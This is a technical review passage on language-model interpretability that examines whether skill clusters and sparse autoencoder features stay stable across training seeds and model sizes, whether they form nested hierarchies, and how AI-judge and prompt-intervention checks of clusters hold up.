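Gordon and colleagues show that clusters in Pythia-14M reflect more than the token. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into a different cluster from asterisks used for italics, and the opening bracket of a function falls into a different cluster from that of a multiple-choice option. Different tokens can also share a cluster. One cluster contains the letters h, u, y, o and w as variable names after a multiplication sign, and another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". Given these examples, some clusters would probably pass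 the stricter test. But the examples come from the smallest model, and they don't show how many of the 510 clusters would still beat a matched control in a larger one.

### A change of measurement in the same model

Gordon and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps interpret the table, although they designed it for another purpose. Their usual method draws weights near the trained ones and favours those that keep the loss low. In this experiment, they instead added Gaussian noise to the weights without regard to the loss, and kept the model, the samples and the clustering algorithm the same.

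The variant gave 288 clusters instead of 510. These were smaller, averaging 567 samples, so together they covered at most about a fifth of the data. Their tokens were also less varied, with an average entropy of 0.94. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. The team concludes that the usual method captures structure that plain noise does not, which seems reasonable given the lost distinctions.

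Changing the measurement alone reduced the number of clusters from 510 to 288, a drop of 222. With the usual method, moving from Pythia-14M to Pythia-31M reduced the number by 152, and moving to Pythia-70M reduced it by 256. A difference of this size between two models is therefore weak evidence that they have learned different skills. Both versions of the measurement used the same samples, so an ARI between them would have shown how closely the 288 clusters match the 510, but the paper doesn't give one.

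It also gives no agreement scores for its claim that the clusters are robust to reasonable changes in the conductance threshold and the number of neighbours. The claim may well be true, but readers can't tell whether "robust" means that nearly all samples stayed in the same cluster or that the same kinds of pattern reappeared.

The team's other check compares the clusters with SAE features. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features per layer. For each cluster, they took up to 30 samples and looked at a window of about 60 tokens around each predicted token. A feature counted as unusually active if its activation at the predicted token was at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile for that window. A cluster had a match if one of the most active features met this condition in at least 80% of the samples. Of the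 510 clusters, 259 (51%) had a match.

To check that the matched features were specific, the team measured how often they were unusually active in samples from 20 other clusters chosen at random. The rate was below 5% for almost all the features. But most randomly chosen clusters contain different tokens, so a feature that responds to every question mark would easily pass this check. The full list of matches suggests that this happened, because three separate clusters of question marks have the same matching feature. Other matches are harder to explain, such as the single feature matched to the variable name v after "Let", the command "usepackage" in scientific documents and part of an Enron email address. The 51% therefore includes some matches that are too broad and perhaps some that are accidental.

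A stricter rule would lower the figure, but a low figure wouldn't necessarily count against the clusters, because the comparison changes both the model and the method. Even when two SAEs are trained on the same model, more than half of their features can fail to match by Paulo and Belrose's standard.

### Susceptibilities in four training runs

Pythia models of different sizes also start from different random weights, so two models with 14 million parameters might differ almost as much from each other as either does from one with 31 million. Researchers need several training runs at each size to separate the effects of size and training seed.

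In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared susceptibility vectors in four training runs of a very small model, with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. The runs differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training data. For each run, they computed vectors for samples from the same 13 kinds of text and mapped them using UMAP, a program that places similar points close together. They coloured each sample according to eight patterns defined in advance, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences.

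The same patterns occupy corresponding regions in all four maps, with word endings on one side and repeated sequences on the other. Each map also has a protruding "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Wang and colleagues call the similarity "astonishing", especially as the runs use different heads for the same job. In the second layer, heads 6 and 7 continue repeated sequences in the first run, but heads 1 and 3 do so in the fourth.

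This difference shows why it is better to compare groups of samples than the vectors themselves. Renumbering the heads changes every vector but not the distances between samples, so the clusters stay the same. The distances could still differ if one run used two heads for a job and another used only one, as happened here with repeated sequences.

The runs differed most obviously in how the spacing fin developed. In the first two runs, a group of spacing tokens broke away from the main body during training and later rejoined it. This did not happen in the other two. The team can't explain the difference because it studied the first run much more closely than the others. It also notes a tension between wanting the runs to look alike and wanting the method to detect real differences between them.

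The maps are encouraging, but they don't test whether clusters are stable, because the team did not cluster the samples or calculate an agreement score. Eight broad patterns can stay in the same places on a map even if the hundreds of smaller groups within them change completely. The patterns depend heavily on the predicted token, so the objection about shared tokens also applies. UMAP can distort large distances and make the data look more evenly spread than it is. To reduce this risk, the team ignored any feature of the map that disappeared when they changed UMAP's settings.

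### Ten runs at each of five sizes

The models for a proper test already exist. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the original Pythia models, making ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The set includes Pythia-14M, which Gordon and colleagues clustered, and Pythia-70M, which Michaud and colleagues used for QDG. Nobody appears to have published a clustering of samples across these runs. Doing so with QDG would take fairly little compute, because the similarity table takes only a few hours per model. Ten runs would give 45 pairs of clusterings to compare at each size.

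Van der Wal and colleagues instead compared the models' performance. Accuracy varied little between runs of the same size, but individual answers varied much more. They measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. By the end of training, kappa between runs was about 0.5. If four options are equally popular, this means two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Models can therefore be equally accurate overall while succeeding on different questions, and their skill clusters might differ similarly.

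Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss. A researcher who picked two of the ten at random would have a 38% chance of including at least one outlier, and the comparison might make the clusters look less stable than they usually are. This is a good reason to use more than two runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel looked at individual predictions in five of the ten runs at each size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how far apart two runs are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities for the next token s:

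KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_s p(s) · log(p(s) / p′(s))

This measure is zero if the two runs give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The researchers averaged it over 4,662 positions in text from The Pile. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, although each was still getting better at predicting the text. After about 2,000 training steps, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again. Runs of the smallest model hardly converged and ended about as far apart as they had begun.

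The existing lists of skills, from Gordon and colleagues and Michaud and colleagues, both come from very small models. If training seeds affect clusters as they affect predictions, a list from a single run is least likely to generalise when the model is this small.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that training runs agreed more on common tokens and on function words such as "the" than on rare tokens, nouns and verbs. The runs agreed most on tokens that were very easy to predict, which are the only tokens QDG keeps. QDG clusters might therefore be more stable across runs than clusters of ordinary tokens. However, two runs can make the same prediction by different mechanisms, and QDG should detect such differences if it works as intended.

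*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares models by how they distribute attention over the tokens of a document. Average agreement was 0.82 across 225 pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their training seed, and 0.89 across pairs from one model family that differed in size. The seed comparison used longer documents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable and don't show that the seed matters more than size. But the 0.82 suggests that the effect of the seed is too large to ignore when comparing sizes.

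### Learning curves across runs

Another approach is to check whether different runs learn the same samples at the same point in training. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models with 124 million parameters, using different starting weights and data orders. They recorded the loss on a million tokens at 222 points in each run and fitted a smooth curve to each token's losses.

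The curves were consistent across runs. For the median token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Even sudden rises and falls in the loss often recurred. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) similarly reports that the loss on a given token tends to fall at the same time and in the same way across runs. Michaud and colleagues, who compared models of different sizes, had worried that sudden drops might be noise. Within training, at least, many of the drops are repeatable.

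These results suggest that clusters based on loss curves, such as those in *Skill-it!*, would be fairly stable across training runs. A rank of 99.93% still means that about 700 of the million tokens have curves closer to the original than its counterpart. That hardly matters for clusters of several thousand tokens, but small clusters could easily lose members.

Token frequency is also a simpler explanation for the agreement than shared skills. Chang and colleagues found that frequency alone accounts for 76% of the variation in when models learn a token. Two runs on the same kind of text will both learn "the" early and a rare surname late, even if they process them quite differently. As with the susceptibility clusters, a fairer test would compare occurrences of the same token. It would check whether the curve for an occurrence in one run is closer to the curve for that occurrence in another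 run than to the curves for the same token in other contexts.

Loss curves also can't show how a model makes a prediction. Chang and colleagues note that a model could reach the same loss at two points in training by different strategies, for example by relying first on how common a word is and later on its context. Two runs could differ in the same way. Gradients and susceptibilities might reveal such differences, but nobody has yet measured how closely the clusters based on them agree across separate training runs.

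## Whether finer clusters nest inside coarser ones

A list of 100 skills and a list of 400 are compatible if each of the 400 groups lies wholly inside one of the 100. The lists then describe the same abilities at two levels of detail, like counties within states. If the finer groups cut across the coarser ones, some predictions that are together in the list of 400 are separated in the list of 100. Which predictions count as the same skill then depends on the number of clusters, k, that the researcher happened to choose.

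### Three senses of hierarchy

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for at least three relations. The first is nesting, in which the groups from a run with a higher k subdivide those from a run with a lower k. The second is between features, and in *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is, as a feature for food might be whenever a feature for cheese is. The third is learning order, in which a model can't learn one skill until it has learned another.

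None of these relations implies the others. A model might have to learn where sentences end before it can predict capital letters, but full stops and capital letters are different samples, so neither group contains the other. A feature for questions about cheese could have both "food" and "question" as parents. Those two groups overlap, but neither contains the other, so no set of nested groups can include both. Even food and cheese can appear as groups only in separate runs, because a single run puts each sample in just one group.

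### Trees that appear in any data

Some clustering algorithms produce nested groups whatever the data. The one that Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT forms larger clusters only by merging smaller ones, so each of its 1,000 clusters always falls entirely within one of its 500. Clusters of random points would nest in the same way. The nesting reflects the order in which the algorithm merged clusters, and isn't evidence that the model organises its skills that way.

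A real test of nesting runs the clustering separately at each level of detail, so that the algorithm can produce clusters that don't nest. Schindler and Barahona (2023), in *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology*, call a sequence of clusterings hierarchical only if each one nests inside all the coarser ones. K-means and QDG can both produce sequences that fail this condition. The adjusted Wallace index measures how close two runs come to meeting it, and equals 1 when the nesting is perfect.

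Even separate runs can produce nested clusters when the data has no real structure. K-means cuts points spread evenly along an interval into halves at k = 2 and quarters at k = 4, so the index is 1. At k = 3, the middle third straddles the boundary between the halves, but the index is still 0.67. For 400 segments compared with 130, it is about 0.89, because only 120 of the 400 finer segments contain a boundary between coarser ones. An index of 0.89 between two lists of skills might therefore be only weak evidence of real structure, and it needs to be compared with the index for null data clustered at the same two values of k.

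Comparing two levels at a time can also miss conflicts that involve three or more. Suppose one level groups samples 1 and 2, the next groups 2 and 3, and the next groups 1 and 3. Each pair has shared a cluster, but all three samples never have. The scores between neighbouring levels would be the same if the third level grouped 1 and 2 again. Schindler and Barahona detect the difference by treating each cluster as a solid shape with its samples as corners, and gluing the shapes together from the finest level to the coarsest. Three samples joined only in pairs form an empty triangle. This hole remains until a coarser cluster contains all three samples, whereas a perfectly nested sequence never produces a hole.

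*MCbiF* (2025) extends this approach with a second scale parameter and argues that real data often has structure at several scales without being hierarchical. Nobody appears to have applied either method to skill clusters or published a nesting score for QDG at different values of k.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Most of the evidence on levels of detail comes from SAEs, because researchers have trained them in many sizes on the same model. In larger SAEs, several narrower features often replace a broad one, such as algebra and geometry in place of mathematics. This is called feature splitting. If splitting were the only change, the features of larger SAEs would nest inside those of smaller ones.

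Chanin and colleagues found a messier pattern. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word, and looked for SAE features that tracked the letter. In one SAE, a single feature had split into two, one for words starting with a capital L and one for those starting with a small l, which is harmless. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A separate feature for "short" fired instead.

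The "short" feature represented the first letter in place of the general one, which the team calls "feature absorption". Its direction overlapped only a fifth as much as the general feature's with the direction for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much information about the first letter. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. After the team removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

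The cause is the SAE's training objective, which rewards it for using few active features. Suppose the model represents a parent and its child by two directions at right angles. An SAE could use one feature for each, and both would fire on "short". Or the child's feature could include a fraction δ of the parent's direction, so that the parent's feature needs to fire only at strength 1 − δ when the child is present. Chanin and colleagues prove that the SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly for any δ from 0 to 1, while the sparsity cost is

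p_both · (2 − δ) + p_parent

Here p_both is the share of samples with both parent and child, and p_parent is the share with the parent alone. The sparsity penalty falls as δ rises, so it is lowest with full absorption. In the team's simulation, the parent was present in 25% of samples and the child in 5%, always with the parent. Full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25, and the SAE trained on this data learned a parent feature that switched off whenever the child was present. An SAE trained on data where the two occurred independently recovered both correctly.

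The proof compares only solutions of this form, but the team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those that allowed fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

Absorption can hide a hierarchy that the model has. In the simulation, the parent feature was always present when the child was, but the SAE's features didn't show this pattern. Gaps in the nesting of SAE features are therefore weak evidence against a hierarchy in the model.

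### SAEs of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues against researchers' hope that a large enough SAE would find the true list of a model's features. It defines canonical units as a unique, complete list of features that can't be broken down further. The team studied eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

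To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations contained something new, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Features tended to improve the reconstruction if their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. When the second-smallest SAE was compared with the smallest, 657 of its 1,536 features (43%) fell below this threshold, and adding them all to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One was a feature for "make sure", whose closest counterparts in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

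Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart above the threshold, so retraining alone doesn't explain the 657 features without one. But those 657 don't show that the coarser features disappeared. The larger SAE's other 879 features outnumber the 768 in the smaller SAE, so the larger one could have kept all the old features and added new ones.

The evidence that features combine is a bigger problem for the idea that clusters form a tree. Leask and colleagues found features in larger SAEs that were similar to several features in a smaller one. In their example of coloured shapes, a small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two at a time. A larger SAE could have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one at a time, which its training rewards. "Blue square" then has two parents, "blue" and "square". If we grouped samples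 by their strongest feature, the larger SAE's groups might nest inside groups based only on colour or only on shape, but the smaller SAE's groups could be a mix of colour groups and shape groups.

The team looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the directions of the 49,152 features in one of the GPT-2 SAEs. The second SAE represented each direction with about four of its own features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE's features resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined features that smaller ones keep separate.

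The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. In another test, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, though, so a rough hint about the topic would often have been enough. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the SAE size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they didn't test very large SAEs.

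### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, interpret much the same observations as signs of a stable set of features that small SAEs can only partly recover. (Kleinberg also proved the impossibility theorem for clustering.) They start from the postulate that a model's representation of a text x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

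in which each a_i is a fixed direction, each z_i(x) is zero or positive, and at most K of the M terms are active for any text. They call these features atoms. If the texts are varied enough, they prove, any smaller dictionary that gives the same representations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

Their recovery principle concerns SAEs with too few features to hold every atom. Such an SAE should recover the most common atoms, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. More exactly, an SAE with m features recovers atom i if

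p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts in which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The result holds under several conditions:

- The atoms exist, and sums of different small sets of atoms are never nearly the same.
- The SAE can use K features per text, as many as there are active atoms.
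- Its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
- Each atom appears often enough without any given other atom.
- The strengths of the active atoms vary freely, without fixed proportions between them.

A child atom never occurs without its parent, so the pair violates the requirement that atoms appear separately. A second theorem covers families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that the SAE identifies which samples contain each atom, but not that it recovers the atoms' directions, because several sets of directions fit the data equally well. For hierarchies, comparing which samples activate each feature is therefore safer than comparing the features' directions.

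The guarantee is also numerically weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of m. For an SAE with 4,096 features, that is 64 times an unknown constant. The theory therefore predicts that some common features will persist, but not what percentage.

### Tests on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two large embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. The team trained SAEs of nine sizes on about 90 million such vectors, allowing 32 active features per text in the smallest SAEs and 128 in the two largest.

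The theory predicts that many features of a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. For each pair of SAEs, the team found the largest one-to-one matching in which every matched pair of directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

| Features in SAE | Larger sizes tested | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a same-size SAE with another seed, Gemini |
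|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% is therefore the best of these three sizes. At 32,768, the persistence of 48.5% is close to the most one could expect, because only 54.5% of the Gemini SAE's features had a match when the team retrained it with another seed (last column). Most of the instability at that size comes from training the SAE, not from changing its size. At 512, features are very stable across seeds, but many are lost in larger SAEs.

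The threshold of 0.7 is slightly lenient. A direction that mixes a parent and a child equally has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent alone, so it could count as a match for a parent that the larger SAE had absorbed. Matching features by the texts that activate them avoids this problem and still gave substantial persistence, at 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron with 4,096 features. Allowing 128 active features in the smaller SAE changed the direction-based figures to 58.7% and 63.6%. In the team's simulations, where the atoms were known and the SAEs had the right sparsity, over 90% of features persisted by activation. Persistence in the embedding models is much lower, perhaps because the sparsity settings were wrong, or because atoms describe only part of what the models represent.

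The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Between SAEs with 16,384 features, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually almost none did. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its directions can rotate freely when the variation along them is similar. Some of the training sets also overlapped, which would raise the upper end of the SAEs' range. Still, features that were common in both sets of texts were much more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

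To test the third prediction, the team used labels with a known hierarchy: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each label, they chose the SAE feature that detected it best on half of the data, then scored that feature on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest SAEs. Both broad and narrow labels therefore became easier to find as the SAE grew.

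Some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and then returned. The next table shows what share of words with each two-letter beginning activated the best Gemini feature for "starts with a".

| Features in SAE | Words in ah- | Words in ab- | Words in ap- | Words in as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

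At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of these words. Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by how many features the SAE has available for related concepts such as pets, dogs and cats. With one feature, it learns a blend that fires for all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no single feature fires for all pets. With three, it can learn separate features for pets, dogs and cats.

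However, the dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. Since the SAEs with 131,072 features could use four times as many features per text as those with 2,048, the return of "starts with a" in the table may have been due more to sparsity than to size. Chanin and colleagues likewise found that absorption is worse when fewer features can be active. The disappearance and return of a broad feature therefore isn't a clean test of the theory's claim about size.

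The team then searched the largest Gemini SAE directly for parent and child features. They required strong evidence that the parent was active in at least 70% of the texts that activated the child, while the child was active in at most half of the parent's texts. They found 114,762 pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The 70% threshold is much looser than true nesting, and because a feature can have several parents, the pairs form a network rather than a tree.

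### Overlapping features and single groups

Peng and colleagues also ran k-means on the same vectors, with 512 to 131,072 clusters. As k rose, the whole distribution of cluster sizes shifted downwards. Larger SAEs, by contrast, had about as many broad features as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare features.

Part of this contrast follows from how the two methods assign texts, as the team points out. Every text belongs to exactly one k-means cluster, so a new cluster has to take its texts from existing ones. For Gemini, the average cluster must therefore shrink from about 175,000 texts at k = 512 to about 685 at k = 131,072. SAE features can overlap, so a text about cheddar can activate features for food, cheese and cheddar at once. The SAE can therefore add a feature for cheddar without removing any texts from the one for food.

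QDG and the other methods that put each sample in one group have the same restriction. If coarse skill clusters vanish when a researcher raises k, that may be due more to the restriction than to the model. The coarse clusters could still survive as unions of finer ones, which a nesting test would detect. The k-means experiment compared only cluster sizes, so it doesn't show whether the finer clusters nested inside the coarser ones.

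The two accounts of SAE features conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, small SAEs miss features and blend others together, and the recovery principle predicts new features like the 657 that Leask and colleagues found. The accounts differ on whether a large SAE's features can be divided further. Peng and colleagues would treat the Einstein feature as a blend that should separate in a larger SAE with suitable sparsity. In support, they found that the directions for different beginnings of a-words had a median cosine of 0.14 in an SAE with 32,768 features and were nearly at right angles in one with 131,072. But the larger SAE could also use twice as many features per text, and nobody has shown that its features wouldn't split again in a still larger one. Training a second SAE on the directions of the 131,072-feature SAE, as was done for GPT-2, would test directly whether they can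 be divided.

So far there is good evidence that a core of common features survives changes in SAE size, but little evidence that the features form a complete tree. Even the core may not carry over to skill clusters, because an embedding describes what a whole text is about, while a skill cluster groups single next-token predictions by how a model makes them. Peng and colleagues suggest the internal activations of language models as a natural next test.

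### Percolation and the preferred level of detail

If skills formed a hierarchy, one level might still be more natural than the others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) presents a theory of training data that suggests when this would be so. In the theory, all possible inputs are points on a grid with many dimensions. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same rule gives the right output for both, and a cluster is a set of points connected by such links. Brill treats the links as random because a general-purpose learner has no built-in knowledge of how the world is organised.

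Percolation theory, which physicists also use to describe how fluids seep through porous rock, predicts how clusters change as links between points become more common. Below a critical density of links, all clusters are limited in size, while above it one giant cluster contains most of the connected points. At the critical density, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), so the cluster of rank r has a size proportional to r^−2. Brill identifies these clusters with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues.

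The exponent of −2 is much steeper than the −1.24 that Michaud and colleagues measured, and QDG's error on sparse parity is too small to explain the difference. Brill tested the theory on simulated data, not language, so it is better for working out the consequences of such a structure than for describing real text.

A large k would therefore force the algorithm to split real clusters. If sizes followed r^−2 exactly, the largest cluster would hold 61% of the samples, and 10,000 random samples would come from only about 140 clusters. With k = 400, the algorithm would have to split some of these, most likely the largest.

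Those splits may reflect real structure in the data. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) points out that large percolation clusters are fractal, because they contain subclusters, which may contain subclusters of their own, down to the finest detail in the data. In principle, then, there is no limit to the number of features a model could learn, and Brill suggests thinking of them as a tree instead of a set. Feature splitting would naturally result from looking at this tree in more detail. Below the critical density, the separate clusters would be a preferred level of grouping, since no links cross between them. Within a cluster, the same kind of structure repeats at every scale, so there would be no reason to prefer 400 groups to 4,000. Above the critical density, most samples would belong to one giant cluster, so even the top level would not divide naturally into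 many skills.

The sharp boundaries between clusters are a simplification, because the theory treats each link as either present or absent. Brill suggests that links of varying strength might better describe concepts with typical and less typical members. The clusters would then depend on the threshold a link's strength must reach to count. Raising the threshold only removes links, so clusters could split but never merge, and the finer ones would nest perfectly inside the coarser ones in any data. A preferred level would have to appear as a range of thresholds over which the clusters hardly change.

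## Checks from outside the clustering: judges and interventions

Clusters can be stable and still reveal almost nothing about how a model makes its predictions. If someone grouped the predictions by the language of the text, for example, the groups would be the same for every seed and in models of every size. Researchers therefore also need checks that use information the clustering did not, such as a reader's judgement, labels hidden from the algorithm, or the effect of changing the model.

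Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, found clusters of this kind. They divided a model's neurons and a set of 7,000 prompts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons was most active on its own prompts. An AI model then labeled each group based on the prompts that most activated its neurons. In an example with five groups, it labeled one as competitive programming problems, another as creative writing, a third as short, direct queries, and a fourth as text in languages other than English. The last two are formats rather than skills.

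Yu and colleagues also tested their neuron groups on new prompts. They used a simple classifier to predict, from each group's average activity, which of seven categories, such as coding or translation, a prompt belonged to. With 20 groups in a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It reached 79% with groups from ordinary k-means, although those groups did far worse on the team's own measure of a good division. Because two quite different divisions did almost equally well, this test can't show which of them is correct. The team did not try random groups of neurons, which might also have done well.

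### Mathematical solutions grouped by approach

The most thorough outside check so far is in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, by Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues. They asked whether models organise mathematics by topic, such as algebra or geometry, or by approach, such as listing all the cases or eliminating variables. Eight open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each solved the same 3,800 problems, drawn from five sources ranging from computer-generated exercises to competitions. The team clustered whole solutions, so the groups are much coarser than clusters of next-token predictions.

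After a model wrote a solution, the researchers ran the same text through it again and recorded three numbers for each of the model's modules. Two measured the module's average activity over the reasoning. The third was that activity multiplied by the size of the loss gradient, relative to the size of the module's parameters. The researchers compressed these numbers to 20 dimensions and ran k-means separately for each model and source, which gave 40 clusterings with 225 clusters in total.

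The number of clusters, k, was the value between 5 and 12 with the highest silhouette score for each clustering. On the competition dataset MATH, k was 5 for all eight models, the lowest value allowed. The totals for the other sources imply that k was 5 in at least 21 of the 40 clusterings. Many of these might have had fewer clusters if the range had started at 2, so the results don't show that models use about five approaches per source.

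All 40 clusterings had higher silhouette scores than each of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. K-means would beat random partitions even on data with no real clusters, so this proves little. Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the same solutions by the words in them, and these text clusters passed the test in all 40 cases too.

The text clusters matched topics more closely than the activation clusters did. In 82% of the text clusters, more than 70% of the solutions came from one topic, compared with 37% of the activation clusters. The ARI with the topic labels was 0.38 for text and 0.10 for activations. The 37% is somewhat inflated because one source, GSM8K, has only one topic, so all its clusters count as matching a topic. Without GSM8K, the figure is 22%.

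The activation clusters clearly aren't just topics, but they may not be approaches either, since clusters based on solution length would probably match topics poorly too. Length could affect the recorded numbers because the gradients of single tokens partly cancel when the loss is averaged over many tokens. The team reports no control for length. Clustering the solutions by length alone and computing the ARI between those clusters and the activation clusters would show how much of the grouping length explains.

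### What the AI judges compared

The team used two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, as judges of what the solutions in each cluster had in common. The judges saw the five solutions nearest to each cluster's centre. A cluster counted as coherent if the judge could name an approach, not just a topic, that at least four of the five followed. Vague labels such as "algebraic manipulation" did not count.

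Claude accepted 185 of the 225 clusters (82%) and GPT-5.4 accepted 174 (77%). The judges also assessed 80 control groups, each with five solutions picked at random from other clusters of the same model and source. Claude accepted five of these (6%) and GPT-5.4 accepted nine (11%).

This is good evidence that solutions near a cluster's centre resemble one another, but weaker evidence that the clusters are distinct. The five solutions nearest to a centre are also close to one another, whereas the control solutions are scattered. Even if approaches formed a continuum, five neighbours would have more in common than five scattered solutions. A fairer control would take a random solution and its four nearest neighbours, ignoring the cluster boundaries. If the judges accepted about 80% of these groups too, their verdicts would not support the boundaries.

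An average cluster contains 135 solutions, so the judges saw less than 4% of them, and those were the most typical. The approaches they named were also sometimes broad. One cluster mixed problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. The shared approach they named for it was to turn the conditions into equations and eliminate variables, which describes a great many competition problems.

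The judges also read only the problems and solutions, a summary of the cluster's contents and the main labels of the neighbouring clusters, not the activations. Goudarzi and colleagues did not ask them to rate the text clusters, which might have scored just as well because solutions with similar wording often follow similar steps. The 77% and 82% therefore don't show that activations reveal approaches better than the written solutions do.

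Gordon and colleagues checked 12 of their 510 susceptibility clusters by sampling 30 members of each at random, which avoided the bias towards typical members. At least 75% of the sampled members fitted the cluster's theme in 11 of the clusters, and more than 90% did in seven. However, the check had no control groups, and the team had picked some of the 12 clusters for display rather than at random.

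Human judgments of clusters also need controls. In *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers read 400 programming tasks from four gradient clusters and found that 328 (82%) matched their cluster's main category. But they had identified the main categories by reading the same tasks. Random groups would also have main categories, and if one category were very common, most tasks in those groups would match it.

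### Prompts that ask for another approach

In the third test, Goudarzi and colleagues kept the problem fixed and changed how the model solved it. To 50 original problems, they added two paraphrases of each and 130 prompts that asked for particular valid approaches. They then clustered each model's solutions to all 280 prompts separately. These clusters were new, so the test doesn't directly assess the 225 that the judges had seen.

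The team counted a problem as shifted if its approach prompts led to solutions in at least two clusters. They also counted how many paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original. The table's last column is an estimate of how often problems would shift if approach prompts had no more effect than paraphrases.

| Model | Problems that shifted | Paraphrases that stayed | Shifts expected from paraphrase noise, at most |
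|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 72% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 84% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 78% | 47% |
| Ministral-8B | 94% | 82% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 76% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 78% | 72% | 57% |

The estimate is necessary because the two published rates measure different things. One counts how often a single paraphrase leaves the original's cluster. The other counts a problem with three approach prompts as shifted if any of the three solutions lands in a different cluster from the others. Suppose each solution independently stays in the original's cluster with probability q. Then all m solutions stay with probability q^m, so the problem shifts with probability at most 1 − q^m.

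For Qwen2.5-14B, q is 0.78, which limits the rate to 39% for problems with two prompts and 53% for those with three. The 130 approach prompts average 2.6 per problem. If 20 problems had two and 30 had three, the combined limit is 47%, and the observed 60% exceeds it by 13 percentage points. That excess is modest, because with 50 problems chance can easily move such a rate by 7 points. The excess is 7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 54 for Ministral-8B.

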